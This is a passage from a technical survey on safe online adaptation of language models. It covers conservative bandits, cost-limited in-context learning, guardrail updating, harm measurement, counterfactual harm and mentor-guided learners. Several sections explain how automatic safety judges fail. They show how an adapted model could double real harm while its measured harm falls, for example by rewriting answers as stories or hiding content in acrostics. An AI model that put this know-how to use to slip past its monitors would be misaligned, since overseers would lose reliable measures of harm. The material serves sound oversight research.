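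Yu and colleagues justify using a linear bandit by noting that the frozen model already scores tools with a weighted sum of the hidden state. But CLUCB requires each tool's success rate to follow a linear formula, and the way the model chooses tools does not imply this.

The system would also need the reward that the frozen agent would have received. Once the bandit picks a different tool, the rest of the task unfolds differently, so the frozen agent's reward at later steps is unknown. The operator could assign each whole task to either OLIVIA or the frozen agent, and estimate the frozen agent's average reward per task from past tasks. But the learner would then need a lower bound on OLIVIA's reward for a whole task, even though OLIVIA's behaviour changes as it learns.

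Finally, a deployed agent has no reference list of correct tool choices, and it may learn only at the end whether the task succeeded. In Yu and colleagues' synthetic tests, OLIVIA made the best choice 98% of the time with feedback after every step, but only 36% with feedback at the end. An operator who could solve the feedback problem might do better to start with a few fixed versions of OLIVIA and treat each version as one action, as with the adapters.

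### Learning in context under a cost limit

A model can also learn from a record of earlier attempts in its context, without a separate bandit. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to do this while keeping the expected cost of each episode below a limit, ρ. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network receives the actions, rewards and costs of its earlier episodes, along with the remaining cost allowed in the current one.

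During training, the method subtracts a penalty for episodes whose expected cost exceeds the limit ρ, and increases the penalty while the worst episode remains over the limit. Episodes under the limit do not reduce the penalty, so they cannot offset episodes over it.

In one test, an agent had to find a goal on a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles it could not see. Each step onto an obstacle added 1 to the agent's cost. Obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. Over successive episodes, the agent's reward rose and its cost fell. Across the tests, which also included simulated robots, nearly all episodes stayed within the cost limit, and higher limits led to higher rewards.

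These results suggest that a fixed network can learn to explore cautiously, but they provide no safe-baseline guarantee. The theorem concerns the solution that training would reach under ideal conditions and does not guarantee safety on unfamiliar tasks. Because the collision limit is a fixed number, it may permit far more collisions than the policy the agent replaced would have caused. The agent also has no trusted policy to fall back on when the evidence is weak.

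Later work keeps the fixed limit. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how much of that limit remains during an episode, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on logged data.

Language models can also improve when their context includes earlier attempts and rewards, but this learning happens inside the model and produces no confidence bounds. To apply a conservative test, the operator would have to measure the model's performance from outside, and that performance can change as the context grows with each attempt.

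### LiSA: cautious changes to a guardrail

A *guardrail* is a check that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed guardrail and improves it using reports of its mistakes. A language model turns these reports into general rules, such as one allowing professionals to share public information.

For each rule, LiSA counts the supporting cases, s, and the contradicting cases, c. It uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution is at least 0.55. If every accuracy is treated as equally likely beforehand, a rule that passes has at least a 95% chance of being right more than 55% of the time. With no contradicting cases, four supporting cases give 0.549, which is just too low, and five give 0.607. Where similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA also creates narrower rules, which are exempt from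 this test. If it finds no usable rule, it relies only on the original guardrail.

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions. The table shows average F1 scores on the final day, including those of ReasoningBank, an existing method that learns general rules but has no confidence test.

| Method | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
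|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The confidence test accounts for much of LiSA's resistance to wrong reports. When 20% of reports were wrong, removing the test lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854.

Like a conservative bandit, LiSA requires evidence before it departs from the baseline, but it does not compare its total performance with the baseline's. Its threshold of 0.55 stays the same however good the original guardrail is. If that guardrail were right 80% of the time on the relevant cases, a 5% slack would require a threshold of 0.76, and a rule would need ten supporting cases instead of five, with no contradictions. Kim and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a rule's expected error is at most 50%, and they note that it does not cover the system as a whole.

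The counts can also be misleading, because LiSA receives reports only about mistakes. Suppose the guardrail allows 100 similar requests, five of which it should have refused. LiSA would receive five reports in favour of refusing and none against. A rule to refuse all such requests would pass the test, although it would be wrong 95% of the time. Contradicting reports would arrive only after the rule started blocking legitimate requests.

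### The closest systems so far

No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to enforce a cumulative baseline constraint on a language model. Several come close but constrain something else. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) uses a bandit to choose between language models, but its constraint limits costs. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a language model proposes rules for managing inventory, and the system adopts only those certified as safe relative to a reference rule. That guarantee covers the inventory rule, not the language model's behaviour.

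*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting the risk of a policy that the system updates in rounds. The method assumes a safe fallback policy with a risk of at most ρ. In each round, it estimates the risk of several versions of the new policy and adds a margin to each estimate to cover the largest likely underestimate among them. If ρ is 10% and the margin is 3 percentage points, only versions with an estimated risk of 7% or less qualify.

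Guo and colleagues' method, like Prinster and colleagues' earlier one, has to approximate the weights for past records. It uses a table of how likely each policy was to produce each record, rescaled until every row and column sums to 1. The method kept risk at the target level in tests that included safe question answering and filtering medical claims.

The limit applies separately to each round, so good results in earlier rounds do not permit more exploration later. The guarantee is also *asymptotic*, meaning it holds only as the number of rounds grows indefinitely, so it offers the least assurance in the early rounds, when the system has the least data.

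Other systems test each change before users see it. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a model's current instructions with a proposed revision on the same labelled questions. It starts with a score of 1 and ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. It multiplies the score by 1.5 when only the revision is right and by 0.5 when only the current version is right. PACE adopts the revision if the score reaches 20, so eight wins in a row at the start are enough.

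If the revision is no better, the score does not grow on average, because a win is at most as likely as a loss and (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how often the operator checks.

The same kind of test could compare the adapter with the frozen model. If the adapter corrected 10% of the frozen model's answers and changed another 2% from right to wrong, PACE would need a little over 100 questions on average. If those figures were 18% and 10%, the net gain would still be 8 percentage points, but PACE would need about 800 questions.

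ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems. The usual rule is to keep any change that raises the test score. When one real improvement was available, 30–42% of the changes this rule adopted brought no improvement on fresh questions, while PACE adopted only the real improvement. PACE's 5% limit on false adoptions applies to each change separately, so 100 useless proposals could still lead to five false adoptions on average.

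*SGM* (2025) and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead divide one error allowance among all the changes. The latter also corrects for the fact that adopting a change can alter the cases later used to judge the system. *SAGE* (2026) compares results question by question, because an average can rise while some answers get worse. With DeepSeek-V4 on one mathematics test, it reduced the rate of these regressions from 36.5% to zero.

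Small permitted losses can still accumulate. If a test accepts changes that lower accuracy by up to 1 percentage point, ten changes could lower it by 10 points. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) allows such a margin, but also bounds the expected size of the largest drop from any earlier version to a later one. This bound comes closer to a safe-baseline guarantee, although it applies to the quality of each version rather than the total reward users receive over time.

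When an operator has enough labelled questions that resemble real use, testing before deployment is usually better than exploring on users, because no user receives the failed answers. A conservative learner is more useful when only deployment can show whether an answer worked, such as whether a suggested repair fixed the customer's printer.

### Scoring candidates before acting

A language model can answer a request twice, with and without an adapter, and show the user only one answer. If an automatic scorer rates both, the learner also gets feedback on the answer that nobody saw. Zonlex cannot get such feedback, because a page that nobody sees gets no clicks. With feedback on every action, a learner can keep its total shortfall constant without giving up much. In the adapter example, the operator could score thousands of the adapter's answers while users continued to see only the frozen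 model's.

But the confidence bounds then apply to the scores, not to the answers' true quality. Suppose 72% of the adapter's answers are acceptable, but the scorer accepts 77%. With enough data, the adapter passes the 76% requirement. Over 100,000 requests, it would then fall 4,000 acceptable answers short of the constraint, and scoring more answers would not reveal the problem.

People could check a random sample of the unseen answers and correct the average score for the errors they find. If they disagreed with the scorer on 5% of answers, estimating this correction would take about a quarter as many human labels as estimating the success rate from labels alone. However, neither people nor a scorer can always tell what would have happened next. For example, they may judge a repair suggestion plausible without knowing whether it would have fixed the printer.

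*Learning Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) research agenda, raises the related question of whether techniques like online training could work during inference, on candidate actions instead of final ones, in settings where a single error could cause large-scale harm. Online training updates a model on the situations it currently faces, which reduces errors caused by differences between training and use. But UK AISI notes that online training's guarantees limit only average regret, so single errors could still occur.

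Suppose a model would choose 20 bad actions on a new kind of task before learning to do it properly. With ordinary online learning, it would carry out all 20. If an overseer checked each proposed action first and caught 90% of the bad ones, the model would carry out about two. It could still learn from the other 18, which would do no harm.

This would greatly reduce the losses from exploration, but a single disastrous action could still occur. The overseer would have approved the two bad actions it missed, so training would make the model more likely to repeat them. If the overseer's verdicts were also used as the rewards in a cumulative constraint, those two actions would count as successes and add to the budget.

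## What must be true of the harm measure?

A conservative algorithm works only with recorded numbers, so an overseer's mistakes can add to the budget. The *harm measure* is the score, label or verdict that stands in for actual harm in those records. Deb and colleagues, for example, assume that the learner observes a cost after every action it tries, that each cost lies between 0 and 1, and that random errors in the costs average out. They also add up the costs of all rounds. Prinster and colleagues likewise need a recorded loss, with a known maximum, for every response in the calibration data. Comparing two policies also requires a measure that means the same thing for both. A missed click on a web page meets these conditions easily, but many harms from language models do not.

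### Harm that nobody records

The person harmed may not be the user. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and, months later, copies them into a reply to another diabetic patient. The first patient never sees the reply, and the second may find it helpful and rate it highly, so a learner that relied on ratings would count it as a success.

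Even when users suffer the harm themselves, they may report one policy's errors more often than another's. Suppose they report one in five of the baseline's harmful answers, because its errors are obvious, but only one in twenty of the adapted model's, because its errors sound plausible. If adaptation doubles the harm rate from 1% to 2%, reports fall from 2 to 1 per 1,000 users. The operator could discover the increase in harm by following up with a random sample of users, but would still miss people like the first patient.

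Late reports can also hide harm from the learner. If an adapted model serves 1,000 people a day, harms 2% of them, and each harm takes 30 days to be reported, it will have harmed about 600 people before the first report arrives. A learner that counts unreported outcomes as harmless would build up its budget during that month. It could instead count every pending outcome as harmful until the result is known, which is safe but slows adaptation. If the baseline harms 1% of users and the learner may exceed its total harm by 5%, each baseline answer with a known outcome adds only 0.0005 to the budget, so it would take about 2,000 such answers to cover each pending trial.

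Operators can set up a reliable record of some harms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues placed unique marker strings among the credentials in an agent's files, then searched for those strings in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and its tool logs. The search requires no judgment and catches leaks that don't appear in the visible reply, but it measures only one kind of harm.

### How bad harm can be, and how it builds up

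The proofs need a limit on how bad a single outcome can be, because one unseen disaster could otherwise outweigh any amount of good data. This limit strongly affects how many records the baseline needs to pass a test. Suppose 5% of the baseline's answers waste a user's afternoon, and the operator will accept twice the baseline's average harm. If a wasted afternoon is the worst possible outcome and scores 1, the baseline passes Prinster and colleagues' pessimistic test after 18 typical records. If the scale must also cover an injury 1,000 times as bad, the baseline needs about 20,000 records, even if no injury ever occurs. The operator could avoid this by scoring every harm as 1, but then an injury would count no more than a wasted afternoon.

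Adding up the harm from each round is reasonable when that harm depends only on the round's situation and action. This may not hold for a system with a memory. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant reads that one employee will receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and stores a summary saying that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000. Measuring harm round by round would attribute it to the final answer and treat storing the summary as harmless, so the learner would not learn to stop storing such summaries.

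Harm rates can change as a system accumulates experience. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested systems on the same questions with different amounts of stored history, and violations caused by memory tended to become more common as the history grew. An operator who measures harm only in the first week could therefore underestimate the harm rate in the tenth week.

The baseline's harm rate can change too. The researchers also ran assistants with and without memory on 1,867 Enron emails, sent between January 2000 and August 2001 as the company approached collapse. The emails became more sensitive over time, which affected both assistants. If an operator had compared the assistant with memory to the baseline's earlier record, some of the effect of the changing emails would have been mistaken for an effect of memory. The operator would therefore have to keep measuring the baseline on current requests.

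### When harm is rare

Suppose the baseline harms 1 user in 1,000 and the slack (α) is 0.05. A constraint on rewards would allow about 51 harms per 1,000 users, so the operator needs a constraint on costs, which allows only 1.05 per 1,000. However, the model must then follow the baseline for about 20,000 rounds before it can try one action whose harm is unknown.

One trial provides almost no information about such a rare harm. Even 300 trials without harm support only the claim that the rate is below about 1%, which is still ten times the baseline's rate. A policy that harmed 1% of users would have a 5% chance of harming no one in 300 trials.

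To support a limit of 1.05 per 1,000 with the same confidence, the adapted model would need about 2,850 trials without any harm. A model exactly as safe as the baseline would complete that many trials without harm only 6% of the time. If the test allowed some harms, a model as safe as the baseline would need over a million trials for an even chance of passing, and a model that caused half as much harm would need about 9,000. These numbers are for a single planned check. A learner that checks before every round needs more trials.

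The operator can find harms faster by testing prompts that are likely to cause them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested questions that had already led to violations in a pilot run. They warn that the resulting rates do not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The operator would still need to know how common such prompts are and whether the adapted model fails on other prompts.

### A judge can report an improvement when harm doubles

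People can't label millions of responses, so operators often use an automatic judge, usually another language model. The judge's mistakes can hide an increase in harm even if its error rates are the same for both policies. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of safe ones. If the true harm rate is 0.1% for the baseline and 0.2% for the adapted model, the measured rates are about 1.1% and 1.2%. The adapted model's measured rate is only 9% higher, so it passes a constraint that allows 10% more harm than the baseline, although its true harm rate is twice as high.

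The result can be worse if the judge's accuracy differs between the two models. Suppose the true harm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, but the judge catches 90% of the baseline's harmful answers and only 40% of the adapted model's. Even if the judge never flags a safe answer, the measured harm rate falls from 0.9% to 0.8%. The adapted model would pass even with no slack, and more data would not correct the error.

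Best-of-N and other methods that search for high-scoring responses can create this difference themselves, by favouring harmful answers that the judge misses.

### How much do judges' errors change?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a human annotator check the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of responses, each with one response written without memory and one written with it.

| Responses | Harmful, according to the annotator | Flagged by the judge | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
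|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 9.7% | 13.3% | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| With memory | 20.7% | 33.6% | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

The judge missed only six harmful responses in total, but it was almost four times as likely to flag a safe response when the assistant had used memory. Harm rose by 11 percentage points according to the annotator and by 20 according to the judge. In this case, the error would make a conservative learner too cautious.

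The judge's accuracy also depended on the setting. On 252 pairs set in a simulated university registrar's office, its false alarms rose from 3 without memory to 58 with it. Some occurred because the judge treated giving students their own records as a leak. On 186 pairs based on real Enron emails, the judge raised no false alarms without memory and only two with it.

Other judges miss more harm when only the style changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses as stories while keeping their meaning. Human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels, but the judges' verdicts often changed.

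| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original style | Harmful responses missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% |

Each percentage is based on only 50 harmful responses, so the small differences may be due to chance. Rewriting responses as bullet points had little effect on any of the judges.

The HarmBench judge also flagged fewer safe responses in story form, 14% compared with 22% in the original style. With these error rates, an adapted model could switch to story form and double its harm rate from 1% to 2%, while the rate measured by the judge fell from about 23% to 15%. The false-alarm rates come from a benchmark of harmful requests, so they may be lower in ordinary use. But when most responses are safe, a change in false alarms can easily hide a change in harm.

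A judge's accuracy also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. If an adapted model attracts more financial questions, its reported harm rate could fall because the judge misses more of the unsafe answers.

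Averaging over several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language responses, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe content hidden in acrostics, where the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges facing deliberate attacks were often little better than chance, even when they agreed with one another. However, it tested the judges only on responses that another judge had already flagged.

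Some judges remain accurate when the form of a response changes. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. They agreed closely on which responses were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the judge was about equally reliable in all three forms. A judge may therefore still be accurate on an adapted model, but an operator needs labelled responses from that model to find out.

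### Correcting the judge with human labels

A small sample of human labels can reveal a judge's error rates, which the operator can then use to correct its reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that was first developed for medical screening. Applied to harm, it is:

true harm rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

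Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones. If it flags 6.7% of all responses, the corrected harm rate is (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%.

When harm is rare, this correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The corrected harm rate would be 3.1% if the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, and 0.8% if the false-alarm rate were 6%. To estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within 1 percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 safe responses.

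Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the responses under evaluation. The proportion of harmful responses can differ between the two, so the method is suitable for reusing an old sample. But the assumption fails in the example where the judge's catch rate falls from 90% to 40%. If the operator corrects both reports using the baseline's catch rate, the estimates are 1% for the baseline and 0.9% for the adapted model, which still favours the more harmful model.

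*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that judge errors can reverse a comparison between two language models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges each rated it about 12 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the apparent deficit to 22 points for one judge and 33 for the other. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. That difference is small for a poor judge, so the correction magnifies any mismatch between the models.

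When Fiedler used a separate labelled sample for each model and switched to a correction called *prediction-powered inference*, Gemma came out 13 to 15 points ahead. The estimate correctly put Gemma in front, but the lead was about three times too large. Fiedler measured correctness, not harm, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no verdict.

Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each model and treating a large difference as a warning. This check helps, but passing it doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the check found no clear difference in how accurately the judges assessed them. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind the other model, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie.

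Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average score by its average error in a human-labelled sample. That average error must be the same in the labelled sample as in the remaining responses. An operator can ensure this by sampling from the adapted model's current responses, but if the model keeps learning, the operator will need new labels as its behaviour changes.

Labeling the adapted model's responses separately also reduces the benefit of having a judge. In the example with a 2% harm rate, people would need to label about 2,500 random responses to find 50 harmful ones. From those 50, they could estimate the judge's catch rate at 40%, give or take 14 points. But with the same 2,500 labels, they could estimate the harm rate at 2%, give or take about half a point, without any judge.

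If a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, a correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) attributes this result to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025). The saving was larger in the earlier example of scoring unseen answers because the scorer made far fewer mistakes than the adapter. An operator with one of the most capable models may not have a clearly better judge.

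Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of model responses. None was accurate enough to make their corrected estimate more precise than one based directly on the same number of human labels, although the strongest judges came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. This could help when a judge is reliable on violence but not on finance, provided the operator knows which kinds of output need separate error rates.

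A cautious operator could also assume a minimum catch rate. If the judge catches at least 40% of any model's harmful answers, keeping the reported rate below 0.42% ensures that the true harm rate stays below 1.05%. This limit protects against the doubling of harm in the example, but it would also reject an exact copy of the baseline, which has a reported rate of 0.9%.

### The same harm rate can affect different people

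Even a perfectly accurate harm rate does not show who is harmed. Suppose the baseline and the adapted model each harm 100 of 10,000 users. If they harm the same 100 people, switching to the adapted model makes nobody worse off. If they harm entirely different people, switching harms 100 users whom the baseline would not have harmed and spares another 100. The harm rate is 1% in both cases, so a constraint on total harm cannot distinguish them.

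In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Survivors | Patients the treatment saves | Deaths that would not have happened without treatment |
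|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Both treatments leave 80 survivors, but only the second kills people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues define *counterfactual harm* as how much worse a person's outcome is than it would have been under a chosen *default action*, or zero if it is no worse. Benefit is how much better the outcome is. The average improvement over the default is benefit minus harm, which is 30 − 0 for the first treatment and 40 − 10 for the second.

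A decision-maker who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the first treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra penalty for harm. In their example, a statistical model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one could reduce counterfactual harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement in symptoms.

### Which default should the comparison use?

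The main objection to this definition is that whether an action counts as harmful depends on the default it is compared with. If a doctor withholds treatment 1 and the patient dies, the doctor has caused harm relative to the standard treatment but not relative to doing nothing. Richens and colleagues accept this. They argue that a treatment's effectiveness also has no meaning without a comparison, and that the context usually suggests a suitable default. The standard treatment is a natural default for a doctor with a duty of care, while doing nothing is more natural for a passer-by.

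For an adapted language model, the default could be the frozen model's answer, a refusal or advice from a professional. A safe-baseline guarantee in effect uses the frozen model as its default. By that measure, the adapted model causes no harm when it gives a dangerous answer that the frozen model would also have given, even though the user would have been better off with a refusal.

The simple comparison can also miss harm when a backup cause would have led to the same outcome. Suppose a model gives a thief working instructions that the thief would otherwise have found on a website. The victim would have lost the money either way, so the comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues address this by separately measuring an action's direct effect, holding other people's responses to it fixed. If the thief's decision not to visit the website is held fixed, the model's instructions count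 as harmful. The operator must then choose which responses to hold fixed as well as which default to use.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action is harmful if it causes an outcome below that level and another action could have led to a better one. The paper's test of causation is broader than whether the outcome would have been different without the action.

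Richens and colleagues reply that this definition can blame people who could not have helped. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The definition counts the officer's inaction as harmful, even though the soldier would have died either way. Measuring harm against a fixed level of well-being can also miss the harm done by a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings, because the victim may still be very well off.

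### Why data cannot usually settle who was harmed

Each patient is either treated or not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Suppose a trial shows that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. The treatment could have caused anywhere from 0 to 20 deaths per 100 patients. A larger trial would estimate the survival rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. Richens and colleagues supply the missing information with a causal model of how each person would respond to each action, which requires assumptions that the trial can't fully test.

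The same limits apply to a language model. If the baseline and the adapted model each harm 1% of users, the share of users harmed only by the adapted model could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. Measuring harm separately for each group can narrow the range. For example, if the harm rate among Spanish speakers rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, switching to the adapted model must have harmed at least 1% of them, even if lower harm among other users keeps the overall rate unchanged.

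Unlike a doctor, an operator can compare both outcomes for the same case by generating both models' answers to the same prompt. Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted a violation as caused by memory only if the response with memory was unsafe, the matching response without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the stored history. The judge found 161 such cases among the 855 pairs, and the human annotator confirmed 81 of them.

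The last condition matters because language models choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a harmful answer to each prompt 1% of the time and answers a prompt twice independently, the first answer will be safe and the second harmful 0.99% of the time. Without evidence of where the harmful content came from, the operator could mistake this random variation for harm caused by a change of model. The operator also can't tell from paired answers what the user would have done after reading the other answer.

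## What if one bad action cannot be undone?

A limit on the total allows a long run of failures after a long safe record. After showing the usual page to 1,000 people, Zonlex's learner has earned 500. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires an average of 0.45 per visitor, so 500 is enough through the 1,111th visitor. The learner could show the next 111 people a page that earns nothing. After showing the usual page to a million people, it could show such a page to the next 111,111.

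Zonlex may be able to tolerate this, because money from a good month can pay the bills in a bad one, but a hospital could not accept 111 useless treatments in a row.

### When returning to the baseline does not help

Conservative algorithms also rely on the baseline to rebuild the budget. Suppose that after 1,000 visitors, when the budget is 50, one action wipes Zonlex's customer database, and every page, including the usual one, earns nothing from then on. The budget then falls by 0.45 per visitor whatever the learner does, and the constraint fails at the 112th visitor after the wipe. Conservative UCB could still have approved the action, because its test counts only the reward lost in that round. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an action can be safe in a single step and still lead to states from which no policy can satisfy the constraint. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, avoids the problem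 by assuming the system can always get back to every state.

A learner can also satisfy the constraint while causing permanent damage. If an action lowered the usual page's earnings from 0.50 to 0.46 for good, the learner would still be above 0.45 and could satisfy the constraint forever, but the company would lose 0.04 on every future visitor.

### A limit on every round

A per-round constraint rules out the run of 111 failures, but the learner then needs a way to gather information that is safe from the first round. Moradipari and colleagues get this information by making small changes to the baseline's action. When their algorithm has no new action that it knows to be safe, it plays

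(1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random direction.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.50, α is 0.1, and a full step in any direction changes the reward by at most 1. The algorithm then sets ρ to 0.05/1.5, or about 3.3%. Even in the worst direction, the reward is 0.967 × 0.50 − 0.033 × 1 = 0.45, which just meets the constraint.

The algorithm assumes that rewards are linear, so it can infer the effect of a full step from the effect of a 3% step. The learner plays a new action only if that action would be safe under every set of weights in a confidence set like CLUCB's. The number of rounds spent on altered baseline actions grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, but the bound on that number can grow like 1/α⁴, so halving the slack α can multiply the bound by 16. In a simulation with two features, a baseline reward of 0.5 and a required reward of 0.4, the altered actions earned about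 0.475 and the learner met the requirement in every round.

This approach needs actions that the learner can vary slightly in every direction, such as a dose or a price, so it doesn't work for all-or-nothing actions such as sending an email. The learner must also know the baseline's action and, in the basic version, that action's expected reward. Moradipari and colleagues have a variant that needs only a lower limit on the reward, but *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), which extends the method to related tasks, assumes that both the action and its expected reward are known.

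A limit on expected reward still permits disasters. If the baseline always succeeds, a 10% slack allows an action that succeeds 90% of the time and causes a disaster the other 10%. A learner that took this action 50 times would have about a 0.5% chance of avoiding disaster. Even with a slack of 0.1%, a learner that took a 0.1% risk of disaster in each of 1,000 rounds would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one. When harm is irreversible, the operator needs to limit the chance that any occurs over the whole run.

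### Why a learner can't avoid traps alone

A *trap* is a state from which the learner can never make up its losses. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two imaginary environments to show that no learner can reliably avoid traps without help. In the first, action *a* earns 1 every round, while action *b* leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and a wrong guess traps it permanently. Over 1,000 rounds, any learner earns at least about 500 less on average than the best possible total in at least one of the two environments.

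A safe baseline solves only part of this problem. If the operator knows that *a* is safe, the learner can choose *a* forever. But *b* might be a trap or might give twice the reward, and the learner can't find out which without risking the trap. A conservative bandit can try an unknown action because it can lose at most one round's reward by doing so.

The learner therefore needs a source of information other than its own trials. Several researchers have studied learners that can ask a *mentor*, such as a human expert, what to do.

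### Delegating to an advisor

In any round, Kosoy's learner can let an advisor choose the action while it watches. The environment never resets. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment and the advisor behave, one of which must be true. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability, ε, of taking the best action, such as one in ten.

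The learner samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and, for a while, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. If the advisor might, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because the advisor never enters traps. If the advisor might not, the learner delegates to the advisor.

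Kosoy proved that if the learner discounts future rewards so that about T rounds matter, its regret grows like T^(3/4) and the number of delegations like T^(1/4). When T becomes 10,000 times as large, the learner needs only about ten times as much help. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the learner can end up doing much better than its advisor. But the worst-case bound on regret is very loose. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, it is uninformative until T exceeds about 46 million, even if its unspecified constant is only 1.

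### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, in which what happens next may depend on the entire past. The agent keeps the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy whose worst result across those worlds is highest. Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. With β = 95%, the agent considers the first two. If a new action would earn 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, while a familiar one would earn 0.5 in both, the agent chooses the familiar one.

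Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also learns from a mentor. It asks the mentor for help when the mentor would do clearly better than the agent's worst case, according to a random draw from the agent's beliefs, or when every policy has a worst case of zero. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent must include the mentor's true policy among those it considers possible. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help tends to zero.

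They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause any given event that has never happened before. For each such event, the agent's list includes a twin of the real world in which all rewards stop once the event happens. Until then, the two worlds look identical, so no evidence can count against the twin. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the twin, it expects that causing the event would, in the worst case, bring zero reward. It then chooses another action or asks the mentor.

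The operator doesn't have to describe the event, or even think of it, but the agent must be extremely pessimistic. The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If that initial probability is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. The event must also be simple enough for one of the agent's world-models to detect.

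The theorem gives no protection if the mentor causes the disaster. Cohen and Hutter also do not say how quickly requests for help decline, so an operator could not work out how many experts to hire. They offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and in general nobody can compute its beliefs.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

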